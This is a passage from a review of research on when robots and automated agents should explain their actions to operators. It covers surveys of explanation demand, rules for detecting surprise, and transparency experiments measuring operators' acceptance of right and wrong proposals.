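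The link between surprise and demand for explanations is convincing, but the estimate of its exact strength is not. Wang and colleagues wrote every scene to contain an action that people would probably not expect, so the survey includes no routine behavior for comparison. The regression also seems to treat the 120 responses as independent, although each person gave several. People who like explanations in one scene probably like them in the next, and accounting for that would tend to widen the interval.

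Respondents also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. The examples below are again invented.

| Content | Mean usefulness | Example for the inspection robot |
|---|---|---|
| The action only | 1.53 | "Turning round." |
| The overall goal only | 1.59 | "Mapping the second floor." |
| The key contextual factors | 4.38 | "Turning round to take the ramp because the stairs have a gap." |
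| The key factors and a redundant action | 4.06 | The same message, plus "Will then drive along the corridor." |
| Many current beliefs | 3.88 | "Stairs have a gap. Ramp is clear. Battery is at 64%. Arm is folded." |
| Many current intentions | 3.34 | "Will turn round, drive to the ramp, climb it and scan the corridor." |

People clearly preferred to be told the facts that had led to the odd action. Extra detail lowered the score a little, while leaving those facts out lowered it a lot. But the two lowest scores are weaker evidence about the value of status information than they appear, because respondents had just read what the robot did and what task it was doing, and a message repeating either gave them no new information. A message such as "turning round" could still inform an operator who has looked away from the screen for a minute.

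Surprising events are often also dangerous. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines when people in a self-driving car would need an explanation. Its dataset records how necessary an explanation seemed for each of 1,103 driving clips. Demand was highest at critical moments such as near-collisions, consistent with Sadeghi and colleagues' expectation that the need rises with the stakes.

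Explanations of near-collisions are hard to time because the event is over in seconds. A passenger can listen to the reason afterwards, but someone supervising the car may have to brake during those seconds, and would do better to watch the road than to read an explanation. Supervisors who want an explanation may want it afterwards, to help them decide whether the car is fit to continue.

### What people ask when they write the questions

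In all of these surveys, the researchers decided what to ask about. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, instead had 100 people write down what they would ask a household robot, and collected 1,893 questions. Most of the scenes people were shown were short videos of robots doing chores such as folding clothes or frying eggs. Others were written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out, such as moving to the kitchen, cleaning the dishes and returning to its charger. A person reading such a report is in a similar position to an operator who returns to a robot that has been working alone.

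The instructions called for questions that would require the robot to account for what it did, not general ones about the world. Even so, only 190 of the questions (10%) asked why. Much of what people wanted was status information. About 22% of the questions asked for details of the robot's actions, such as "Did you power off the washing machine?" Another 13% asked what the robot could do, and 11% asked how well the task had gone.

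Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each of their questions. After adjusting for differences between people and between scenes, Wachowiak and colleagues found that questions about potential problems scored highest, at 4.01 out of 5. These include "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" and questions about how the robot catches its own mistakes. Why-questions averaged 3.58, and of the 12 categories, only questions about the robot's mental state, such as whether it enjoyed the task, scored lower.

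This seems to contradict the 2024 video study, in which explanations of why did so well. The videos probably account for part of the difference. The chores came from demonstrations published by robotics companies and laboratories, which mostly show robots succeeding. In the 2024 study, success was the only situation in which explanations of why were not in the top two.

The 10% figure understates how often people wanted reasons, because some questions that call for reasons were counted in other categories. "How did you decide where each toy should go when you clean up?" counts as a question about decisions, not a why-question, though a good answer would give the robot's reasons. "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" belongs to yet another category.

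Even with that allowance, the dataset is a useful corrective to research that treats "why?" as the only question worth answering. The what-if questions are particularly relevant to supervision. An operator who learns what the robot will do if its radio link fails before that happens, rather than afterwards, can plan for the failure and will have less to ask when it occurs.

Only 28% of the why-questions named an alternative, as in "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" This supports Miller's earlier point that people often leave the alternative unstated. For the other questions, the robot would have to work out what the person had expected.

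Novices devoted a larger share of their questions to simple facts, such as what the robot did or the state of the room, while more experienced people were more likely to ask how the robot makes decisions or would handle a difficult situation. Only 4 of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot and only 33 had interacted with one, so this is weak evidence that professional operators would ask for reasons more than the public does. People with more positive attitudes towards robots also thought it more important for robots to answer their questions. The 2024 study found no such link, but its participants chose a response to a particular event instead of rating their own questions.

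### How the wording affects demand

Some of the disagreement between surveys comes from how researchers ask the question. People tend to accept an explanation when a researcher offers one because it seems to have no downside. *Identifying Explanation Needs* cites earlier work that calls this the why-not mentality. A yes-or-no question like the one in the kitchen survey is especially likely to encourage it, which may account for part of the 42% demand predicted among people who were not surprised. The video study is less susceptible because participants could also ask the robot to continue without comment, and their ratings changed when the robot succeeded.

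Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, tried to avoid the problem by never offering explanations. They asked 84 people what had confused or frustrated them about the last three programs they had used, and found 315 explanation needs in the answers, across 252 named programs. Some concerned surprising behavior or crashes, but others were about how to do something, such as quoting a group message and replying to it. A robot's operator may likewise ask "why won't it climb?" when they need to know which button to press.

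Open questions also have a weakness, because people have to remember or imagine which explanations they would have wanted. A stronger method is to make people do something to get an explanation. *Identifying Explanation Needs* describes an experiment in which software offered explanations at every point, and the researchers counted which ones people opened. Opening one takes a little effort, so the count reflects how often people wanted an explanation enough to make that effort. But someone has to write an explanation for every part of the program in advance.

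### Waiting for the operator to ask

If designers can learn from surveys when people want explanations, a robot might be able to detect those moments itself. According to Stange and Kopp (2023), in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, the robot must reliably detect that a person needs an explanation, identify what needs explaining, give the explanation, and check that the person has understood it.

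The simplest way to meet the detection requirement is to give people a button or let them ask aloud. A question also helps meet the other requirements, because its wording shows what the person doesn't know. Stange and Kopp describe a social robot that distinguished "what are you doing?" from "why are you doing that?" and answered from a record of the factors behind its current action. In a live trial, users also wanted to ask about earlier actions, which the robot couldn't explain. A later version stored past events in a searchable memory.

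The same trial also showed a problem with explaining only on request, since participants hesitated to ask even though the researchers had told them to. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict when people need an explanation.

### A rule based on expected actions

Wang and colleagues turned their survey result into a rule that tries to predict surprise. For every action *a*, the robot keeps a set N(*a*) of the actions that its user would expect next. Before carrying out a plan with actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the program checks each neighbouring pair:

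1. If *a*ᵢ₊₁ is in N(*a*ᵢ), the robot acts without comment.
2. If it isn't, the robot explains *a*ᵢ₊₁, and the program adds *a*ᵢ₊₁ to N(*a*ᵢ).

The designer can fill the sets at the start with common pairs, such as opening a door and driving through it, or leave them empty, in which case nearly everything prompts an explanation the first time. Each user can have separate sets, which would help at a change of shift, when the new operator has not seen the explanations that the last one received.

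Suppose the inspection robot has a five-action plan: drive to the stairs, scan them, turn around, drive to the ramp and climb it. The operator expects the robot to climb the stairs after scanning them.

| Current action | Expected next | Actual next action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to stairs | Scan stairs | Scan stairs | No explanation |
| Scan stairs | Climb stairs | Turn round | Explain, then add "turn round" |
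| Turn round | Nothing recorded | Drive to ramp | Explain, then add "drive to ramp" |
| Drive to ramp | Climb ramp | Climb ramp | No explanation |

The rule correctly picks out the turn at the stairs. It also triggers a second explanation for driving to the ramp, which the operator could easily have inferred from the first. The rule checks pairs of actions, so it can't detect that the turn and the drive to the ramp belong to one decision.

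The rule fails more seriously the next morning, after a colleague has laid planks across the gap. The robot scans the stairs and turns round again, this time because its radio signal is fading. The rule now treats "turn round" as expected after "scan stairs", so the robot gives no explanation. The operator remembers yesterday's reason and may send the colleague back to check the planks. Because the rule records only the action, it misses that a change in circumstances can make a familiar action surprising again.

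A simple fix would be to store the reason along with the action and explain again whenever the reason changes. Wang and colleagues already have most of what this needs in a second procedure, which works out what the explanation should contain. It gathers the conditions that led to the current plan and lists the robot's next steps up to the one that changes a condition. In the cups example, the condition is that the dishwasher door is closed and the step that changes it is opening the door, so the robot can explain that it is going to the dishwasher to open it. However, storing reasons would lead to more explanations, some of them about differences that don't matter to the operator.

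The rule also misses other cases. As written, it never checks the first action in a plan, because there is no earlier action to compare it with. A robot that stops will also go unexplained unless the designer treats stopping as an action. And because the rule detects only surprises, it misses errors that the operator shares with the robot.

Wang and colleagues ran their program on a simulated household robot and showed that it can detect unexpected actions and produce readable explanations. They did not test it with users, so they could not tell whether it picks the moments that puzzle people.

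### Reading the operator's behavior

A robot could also look for signs that the operator is confused, which would not require a list of everything the operator expects. *Identifying Explanation Needs* lists 39 indicators, drawn from 66 people's accounts of times when they had needed an explanation from everyday software, what they had been doing, and how they had felt.

Mistakes are one group of indicators, and the right time to explain depends on the mistake. With a faulty spreadsheet formula, people wanted help while they were still typing. With a wrong password, an explanation is needed only after several failed attempts in a row, since a single one is probably a typo. Another group, inefficient use, appeared in 25 participants' answers. It includes moving back and forth through a program, which may mean the user is lost. For the inspection robot, equivalent signs might be sending the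 same command three times or switching repeatedly between the two cameras.

These indicators are hypotheses about what to measure. The survey asked people what they did when they needed an explanation, so it doesn't show how often they do the same things when they don't need one. For example, an operator may switch between cameras just to inspect a staircase. Suppose an operator needs an explanation in 5 minutes out of every 100. An indicator that appears in 4 of those minutes and in a tenth of the others would trigger about 14 explanations, and about 10 of them would be unwanted interruptions.

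The team that compiled the catalogue had previously tried to detect explanation needs from skin conductance and blood flow. Some results were promising, but the team concluded that these measurements could not yet detect the needs reliably.

Eye tracking looks more useful. In *Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking*, Wachowiak, Tisnikar and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of people cooking with an artificial agent in a virtual kitchen. They trained a program to recognise when the person was confused and when the agent had made an error. The program worked best with frequent updates based on the last 3 to 5 seconds of data, and gaze data helped more than task information. People looked more at the agent when it made mistakes and looked around the kitchen when they did not know what to do, according to STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak contributes to IEEE and Springer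 journals* (2025).

The distinction is useful because a person watching the agent may need to know why it acted, while a person searching the room may need advice on their own task. But an operator in a van sees the robot and its surroundings together in one small picture on a screen, so the pattern may not hold there. The program also learned from recorded sessions, and detecting a confused moment in a recording is easier than interrupting a person at the right time.

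*From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a working assistant. Thirty-six people read short passages while wearing eye-tracking glasses. An AI model recorded what they were looking at every half second, then used the whole record to estimate which parts had given them trouble. A spoken assistant offered help with those parts. It checked with the reader before explaining, because the same gaze can mean confusion, curiosity or careful reading. People remembered more of the text than they did with an assistant that had no gaze data.

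This is a measured benefit from estimating what people need, though the explanations were about a text rather than an agent's behavior. The assistant also waited until the reader had finished. The researchers chose this after a pilot to avoid interrupting people during a difficult passage, and accepted that help would arrive late. An operator's work has fewer natural breaks than a page of text. A long drive down an empty corridor might serve as one, but an operator whose robot is stuck on the stairs may need an explanation straight away.

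### Asking a language model

A robot could instead ask an AI model whether the situation calls for an explanation. Wachowiak and colleagues gave several language models written descriptions of the 2024 videos and had them rate the same six responses. GPT-4's ratings for explaining why followed people's ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the situations. GPT-3.5's correlation was only 0.54.

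The models tended to give higher ratings than people did, especially for having the robot say what was happening or what it would do next. A robot that followed such a model would probably talk too much. A high correlation with people's ratings doesn't rule this out, because a model can get the order right while rating everything too high.

The version of GPT-4 with image input did worse when it received video frames instead of descriptions, and it failed to describe about half of the scenes correctly. These models are old, and current ones are far better at interpreting video, but the difference still suggests that the difficulty lies in noticing the failure. Someone who writes "the robot tries to grasp a box but throws it off the table" has already noticed it, while a robot with a dirty scanner may not detect that anything is wrong.

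*What Would I Do If...?*, by Love, Andriella and Alenyà, presents a method for generating explanations automatically and in real time outside the laboratory. A robot using this method could explain itself at any moment, but it would still need a way to decide when to do so.

### Viewers and operators

Unlike a person watching a video, an operator may be steering one robot while listening to a colleague on the radio and monitoring a second robot's battery. These tasks should reduce the demand for explanations, as should having seen the robot make the same stop many times. But the operator also sees less of the scene than a viewer does and may have to answer for the result, which gives them more reason to ask. Surveys of viewers don't show which effect is larger, so their ranking of situations is a better guide than the overall level of demand they measure.

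The usefulness ratings in the kitchen survey are also limited because the people who gave them never had to use the explanations. Participants may be right that the key contextual factors are the most useful thing to know, but testing this would require checking whether people who are told these factors predict the robot's next action more accurately or choose a better remedy when it gets stuck.

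Favorable ratings can even be a warning sign. In an online study by Stange and Kopp, 97 people watched six videos of surprising robot behavior, each with a spoken explanation. The explanations made almost all of the behavior seem more understandable, and made three of the four behaviors that people had disliked seem more desirable. This is a good outcome when a companion robot has done something odd but harmless, but if an inspection robot is about to drive onto a sagging landing, an explanation that makes the plan seem more acceptable could lead the operator not to stop the robot.

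## Experiments on judging an agent's proposals

Experiments can test whether an explanation leads people to accept a bad plan, which ratings cannot show. The agent proposes an action, sometimes a wrong one, and the participant accepts or rejects it. The inspection robot, for example, might propose a route to the second floor for the operator to accept or reject.

In many of these experiments, students chose vehicles for simulated military missions. In general, students who could see the agent's reasoning accepted more of its good proposals but were no better at rejecting its bad ones.

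### The SAT model

Researchers often design these displays around the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. The model draws on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017). Level 1 covers the agent's goals and proposed action, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 what it predicts will happen if the operator agrees. The levels are cumulative, so a level 3 display includes the other two.

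A group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of experiments with displays of this kind. Participants send one of two uninhabited vehicles to search an area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. The three scores have different weights in every mission. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain or traffic, which change a vehicle's scores if they lie on its path. The agent proposes one vehicle, and the participant either accepts it or picks the other.

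Suppose travel time carries 80% of the weight. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 24, but rain on vehicle 1's path adds 6 minutes. Vehicle 2 is therefore the better choice, because it takes 24 minutes and vehicle 1 takes 26. If the agent overlooks the rain, it will propose vehicle 1. The table shows roughly what each level would add to the screen in this invented mission, and gives an equivalent for the inspection robot.

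| SAT level | Vehicle display | Equivalent for the inspection robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1: goals and proposal | Proposes vehicle 1, with travel time in the largest row of a table because it matters most | "Goal: reach the second floor safely. Proposed route: north stairs." |
| 2: reasoning | Marks vehicle 1 as better on travel time, and shows which conditions the agent took into account | "The stairs are clear, and the ramp has loose rubble." |
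| 3: predicted outcome | Bars show vehicle 1 arriving in 20 minutes and vehicle 2 in 24 | "Expected arrival: 4 minutes. Risk of slipping: low." |

The fuller display also contains the evidence that the agent is wrong. When the agent takes rain into account, a rain symbol appears above the vehicle's bar. Here the symbol is missing, and a participant can discover this by comparing the bars with the map.

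The researchers call the level 1 display "low transparency" and the display with all three levels "high transparency". Both show the same map and proposal, so the comparison isolates the value of seeing how the agent reached its answer.

### Hits and correct rejections

Accepting a right proposal is a hit, and refusing a wrong one is a correct rejection. A single accuracy figure combines the two, which can hide a problem. These invented counts are for an operator who judges 100 proposals, 80 right and 20 wrong.

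| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Correct rejections | 14 of 20 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 82 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 6 | 8 |

Accuracy rises by six points even though the operator accepts more wrong proposals. Right proposals are four times as common as wrong ones, so the gain from accepting more of them outweighs the loss.

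Showing the reasoning prevents eight needless refusals and adds two wrong acceptances, so it does more good than harm only if a wrong acceptance is less than four times as harmful as a needless refusal. If refusing a good route means a five-minute detour, and accepting a bad one could send the robot through a sagging landing, the operator would be better off without the reasoning, even though accuracy is lower.

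Researchers often summarise such results with two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of right advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. Bias, c, measures their general tendency to agree, with lower values meaning more agreement. In the invented example, d′ rises from 1.56 to 1.90 and c falls from −0.26 to −0.70. People can therefore become better at telling right advice from wrong and still accept more wrong advice. When a study reports that transparency made people more accurate, the correct rejections are worth checking.

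### What showing the reasoning changed

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each, half with the low-transparency display and half with the high-transparency one. Students had up to 25 seconds for each decision. The agent was right 75% of the time, and the researchers warned students it was "only reasonably reliable". After every mission, students learned whether the agent and their own choice had been right.

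Half of the students also saw how confident the agent was. The results below come from the other 64. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85% | 91% | 0.70 |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% | No significant difference |
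| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 0.42 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 | 0.16 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 | 0.34 |

From these averages, the students made about 82 correct decisions per 100 missions with low transparency and between 86 and 87 with high transparency. They wrongly accepted about 7 of the 25 bad proposals in both conditions. Nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting fewer good proposals.

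The benefit looks more valuable next to the students' practice results. The same group chose correctly 84% of the time on 20 training missions without the agent, so an agent that offered proposals without its reasoning seems to have added little to their accuracy, though it did save time. The comparison is rough because the students were still learning during practice.

People decided faster with the bars, even though they had more to look at. The bars included the effect of the rain in the travel time, so participants had less arithmetic to do. Some of the gain may therefore have come from easier arithmetic instead of from understanding the agent.

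In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the two by showing the same kind of bars with and without a proposal. They assigned 142 students to see no bars, bars with only the final scores, or bars that also showed how the agent had calculated each score. Every student completed 60 missions with proposals and 60 without. The proposals were right 82.5% of the time.

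When there were proposals, students with bars chose correctly 91% of the time, significantly more often than students without bars (d = 0.50). When there were no proposals, the bars made no significant difference. If the bars helped only by doing calculations for the students, they should have helped in both cases. The reasoning therefore seems most useful for judging a proposal. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the bars' benefit with proposals was not significantly larger than their benefit without them.

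Students were slowest with the bars that showed only the final scores, taking an average of 19.9 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 15.7 seconds when the bars also showed the calculation and 14.2 seconds with no bars. They also rated their workload higher with the final scores alone than with the full calculation. This is probably because anyone who wanted to check a score without the calculation had to redo the sum. An operator might similarly take longer to evaluate "ramp risk: 7" than "ramp risk: 7, because of loose rubble at the top".

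Unlike in the 2024 experiment, students with bars also had to say after each mission whether the displayed information was accurate. That task probably encouraged them to check more slowly and carefully, which could explain why even the full display slowed students compared with no bars.

### Showing how confident the agent is

An agent could instead tell the operator how likely it is to be right. In the 2024 experiment, 67 students saw a label that described the agent as either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They knew that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the agent was right that often.

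Overall, students with the labels did no better on any measure than students without them. But the students who had the labels clearly used them. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found that these students agreed with the agent more readily, decided faster and reported less workload when it was highly confident.

| | Somewhat confident (right 60% of the time) | Highly confident (right 90% of the time) |
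|---|---|---|
| Hits | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 74% | 64% |

The label changed how readily people agreed with proposals but didn't help them tell good ones from bad. When it indicated doubt, people rejected more bad proposals but also more good ones, and they did the reverse when it indicated confidence. The two shifts roughly cancelled out. The researchers had also hoped that a label indicating doubt would prompt people to study the agent's reasoning, making the label and the reasoning more useful together, but found no sign of this.

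A label may work better if it singles out advice that is more likely to be wrong than right. When advice is right 60% of the time, accepting it is still the better choice for someone who knows nothing else. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. When that aid reported low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw its confidence in each case relied less on wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But a common strategy was to reject every low-confidence recommendation, even the correct ones.

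Confidence labels also don't protect against errors the agent cannot detect. The inspection robot might report high confidence that the stairs have a gap because its dirty scanner shows one every time. The label would then make the operator less likely to question the report.

### Time pressure and higher stakes

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to choose a vehicle. The shorter limit made participants less accurate and increased their workload. High transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure. An operator who has to approve a route in a few seconds may therefore still benefit from seeing the reasons for it, but those reasons probably won't make up for the lack of time.

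In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) varied how much money a wrong choice would cost. Participants could pay to check the agent's advice with a calculator. When more money was at risk, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but their workload was also higher.

In the same experiment, greater transparency did not make people more accurate, but they checked less often and no longer took extra time over risky decisions. Loft and colleagues count these as benefits, and they are if the display gives people the same assurance as a check with less effort. But unlike a calculator, which tests the agent's answer, a display of the agent's reasoning repeats any mistakes that went into it. An operator who stops checking the camera because the robot has given a reason loses an independent source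 of evidence.

### When people choose to see the reasoning

In these experiments, the researchers decided who saw the agent's reasoning. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, instead let participants decide on each mission whether to see it. This measured demand for the reasoning from participants' behavior rather than their stated preferences. The researchers expected that people who had asked for the reasoning would read it more carefully and so catch more errors.

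Two experiments with students used an agent that was right 80% of the time. Each student completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency and 50 with a choice between them. Asking for the agent's reasoning had no drawback, since it appeared at once and did not clutter the screen.

In the first experiment, students first looked at the map for six seconds for each mission, without the proposal or the vehicles' scores. They rated how difficult the mission seemed and then chose a display. In the second experiment, the proposal appeared from the start, and students could click for the reasoning at any time.

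| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| When they could choose | Before seeing the proposal | At any time during the mission |
| Missions on which they chose the reasoning | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 (16%) | 21 (24%) |
| Students who always chose it | 4 (5%) | 12 (14%) |
| Students who varied their choice | 57 (78%) | 55 (63%) |

Students declined the reasoning on most missions even though it was free. The researchers think the effort of reading it was probably the cause. Survey respondents do not face that effort, so their answers may overstate demand for the reasoning.

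Perceived difficulty prompted students to ask for the reasoning. In the first experiment, they gave the missions on which they chose to see it an average difficulty rating of 5.54 out of 10, compared with 3.86 for the others, a large difference (d = 1.03). In the second, 63% of the students who had used the option said they based their choice on difficulty, for example when the map showed several relevant conditions.

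Surprise cannot explain these choices in the first experiment, because the students had not yet seen a proposal that could surprise them. Demand for explanations was about as high in the second experiment, where students had seen a proposal. People apparently also ask for reasons when they doubt their ability to judge what the agent will propose. This fits Gregor and Benbasat's category of needing knowledge to take part in solving a problem better than it fits theories based on mismatched expectations. The experiments do not show whether students asked more often when the agent disagreed with them, a comparison that would have tested the role of surprise directly.

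Students did not ask for the agent's reasoning significantly more often when the stakes were higher. They asked on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, although a wrong choice on a high-risk mission reduced their bonus more. This is evidence against Sadeghi and colleagues' expectation that higher stakes create a greater need for explanation. Losing part of a small bonus is a weak substitute for losing a valuable robot, but similar incentives made people check more often in Loft and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps people worried about a mistake want to check the answer themselves instead of hearing more from the agent that produced it.

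The freedom to choose did not make students better at using the agent. In the first experiment, they accepted 88% of right proposals with low transparency, 91% when they could choose, and 92% with high transparency. Correct rejections and sensitivity did not differ significantly among the three conditions. Similarly, in the second experiment, students accepted more right proposals when they could choose than with low transparency, but correct rejections did not differ significantly. Students reported a higher workload after choosing in the first experiment, but not in the second, which measured workload after every mission.

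It is hard to tell if students asked for the reasoning too rarely. They chose it for the harder missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway, so comparing missions with and without it would be misleading. Always seeing the reasoning also helped less than in the group's earlier work, so the students had little to gain by choosing well. They were novices and still improving, and an experienced operator may know better when to ask.

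Tatasciore and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which people requested the reasoning on 68% of trials. These people decided faster than those who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. Letting operators skip explanations may therefore save time compared with making them read everything. But between a sixth and a quarter of the students in the two newer experiments never looked at the reasoning. If operators behaved similarly, some would never see an explanation that appears only on request.

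### Ship navigators

Professionals may use an agent's reasoning differently from students. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, had 34 navigators interpret the displays of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, half designed to be simple and half to be complex, at four levels of transparency. The levels varied how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

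Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. It was particularly useful in complex traffic, where the system's reasoning was otherwise harder to understand. But when the display also showed this reasoning, navigators took longer to work out the system's decisions and plans.

The navigators took extra time, whereas the students in the 2024 experiment decided faster. The tasks were different, since the navigators had to understand the display but did not have to accept or reject a proposal. A bar chart for choosing between two vehicles can shorten a calculation, while a picture of busy traffic with the agent's reasoning drawn over it gives people more to interpret. A navigator has time for the delay if two ships will meet in ten minutes, but may not if they will meet in ten seconds. The experiment with navigators also does not show whether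 their better understanding would have helped them catch a bad manoeuvre.

### Why the reviews disagree

By 2023, there were enough experiments for several attempts to combine their results. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) give the narrative account that sounds most favourable to transparency. They searched three databases, found 1,714 records and kept 17 experimental studies in safety-critical fields. They concluded that the overall trend favoured transparency but varied with the person's task.

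- Six studies had people respond to an agent's proposals. Transparency generally helped them judge the proposals without raising their workload, but the results for speed were mixed.
- Five had people supervise an agent and intervene when necessary. Most found better performance, and some also found better situation awareness and lower workload.
- Six had people only watch an agent. These gave no clear picture, partly because most did not measure performance.

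Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the task. One exception is *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which describes three experiments in a nuclear power plant simulator. As van de Merwe and colleagues report, licensed operators responded faster and had a lower workload when the displays showed what the automation for individual components was doing. In the second experiment, they rated their situation awareness higher when the system told them which equipment had failed and why, but not when it left out the reason. This is rare evidence that an explanation can help more than status information alone, though the operators rated themselves.

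The third nuclear experiment used an agent that ran the whole plant and showed its activities on separate screens. The extra screens brought no benefit, and operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant. They may have been watching the agent instead of the process. Similarly, an operator in a van could be reading the robot's reasons and miss the camera image of it sliding off a step.

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) calculated average effects instead of describing a trend. Short (2026) gives the results in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a thesis that Wickens co-advised. Dependence here means how much people use the automation's output.

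| Effect of more transparency on | All tasks | Routine work | Recovering from an automation failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

On these figures, transparency greatly reduces errors in routine work but helps less than half as much when the automation has failed, which is when operators most need help. Its effect on dependence, however, is largest after a failure. Depending more on failed automation ought to cause more errors, so the two averages probably come from different sets of experiments.

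Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reached a much more cautious conclusion. The combined results of ten studies were compatible with transparency improving task performance on average across comparable studies, but did not establish that it does.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the same evidence could support both a favourable trend and a cautious average. Suppose, for example, that transparency improves performance by 0.6 in five experiments and reduces it by 0.1 in five others. A reviewer who describes the studies one at a time would report several clear benefits and no serious harm. The average improvement is 0.25, but if each experiment counts as one equally weighted result, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.51. Since that includes zero, a statistician could not conclude that the average effect is positive.

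The real experiments vary at least that much. Bhaskara's review of the first five found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that adding more information sometimes made it worse. Reviewers also differ in what they count as transparency. According to Short, Sargent and colleagues include confidence ratings and the raw data behind a prediction, along with explanations of how a system works. An average benefit across all of these does not show which kind of information helped, and the 2024 experiment found a benefit from showing reasoning but none from showing confidence.

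Poor reporting adds to the problem. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not do a proper quantitative comparison because some studies reported few or no statistics. A meta-analyst has to leave such studies out or estimate the missing numbers, and either choice can change the average.

Tatasciore and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by pooling six of their own group's experiments, which all used nearly the same task. On average, high transparency increased hits and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust, but it did not increase correct rejections. This is the most precise evidence available on how transparency affects people's judgments of proposals, but it covers only one kind of display and one kind of decision, and most participants were students at one university. A designer of rescue robots has to answer Rajabiyazdi's broader question of whether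 transparency can be expected to help in a new setting.

### Agreement with wrong advice

Researchers often report that transparency increases people's bias towards agreeing with an agent. The bias measure, c, also changes when people stop refusing good advice, so a change in c alone doesn't show over-reliance. In the 2024 experiment, c fell from −0.23 to −0.40 among students who saw no confidence labels, while the share of wrong advice they accepted barely changed. They agreed more often mostly because they recognised more of the good proposals.

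Other experiments have found that transparency can do harm. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite one from 2021 in which greater transparency lowered both correct rejections and sensitivity. Pooled results from the Western Australian group suggest this is not the usual outcome in their task. More often, when transparency fails, people catch no more errors than they did without it, even with the evidence in front of them.

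Students could find that evidence. When Gegoff and colleagues asked after each mission whether the agent's information was accurate, students answered correctly 93% of the time with a proposal and 94% without one. Someone who always answered "accurate" would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The slight drop with a proposal was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

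People may not study an agent's explanation closely unless they expect to find something wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft varied how often the agent was right. They report that greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable agent, but not from the more reliable one. Short found a similar trend among people using snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school. The raw data tended to help them more when the forecasts were less reliable. Explanations may therefore be less useful to operators of reliable robots, who have little reason to study each one closely.

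In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants made more accurate decisions when they could see the agent's reasoning, but not when the system told them to take their time and check the display. The system gave these reminders whenever participants' trust in the agent seemed inappropriate.

A more specific request might work better, such as asking the operator to confirm, before approving a detour, that the camera shows the gap the robot says it has detected. The students in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment did well when they had to answer a question like this, but they answered it after choosing a vehicle, and every student who saw the bars had to answer it. The experiment therefore does not show whether asking first would lead people to reject more wrong proposals. The question would also add several seconds to every approval, including the large majority for which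 the robot is right.

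## Experiments on whether to explain unasked, and how early

Operators can read a robot's reasoning whenever they choose if it stays on screen, but a robot that sends its reasons as messages needs a rule for when to send them. It could explain every departure from the plan, wait for a question, or, before setting off, describe how it behaves.

### A search robot that leaves its planned route

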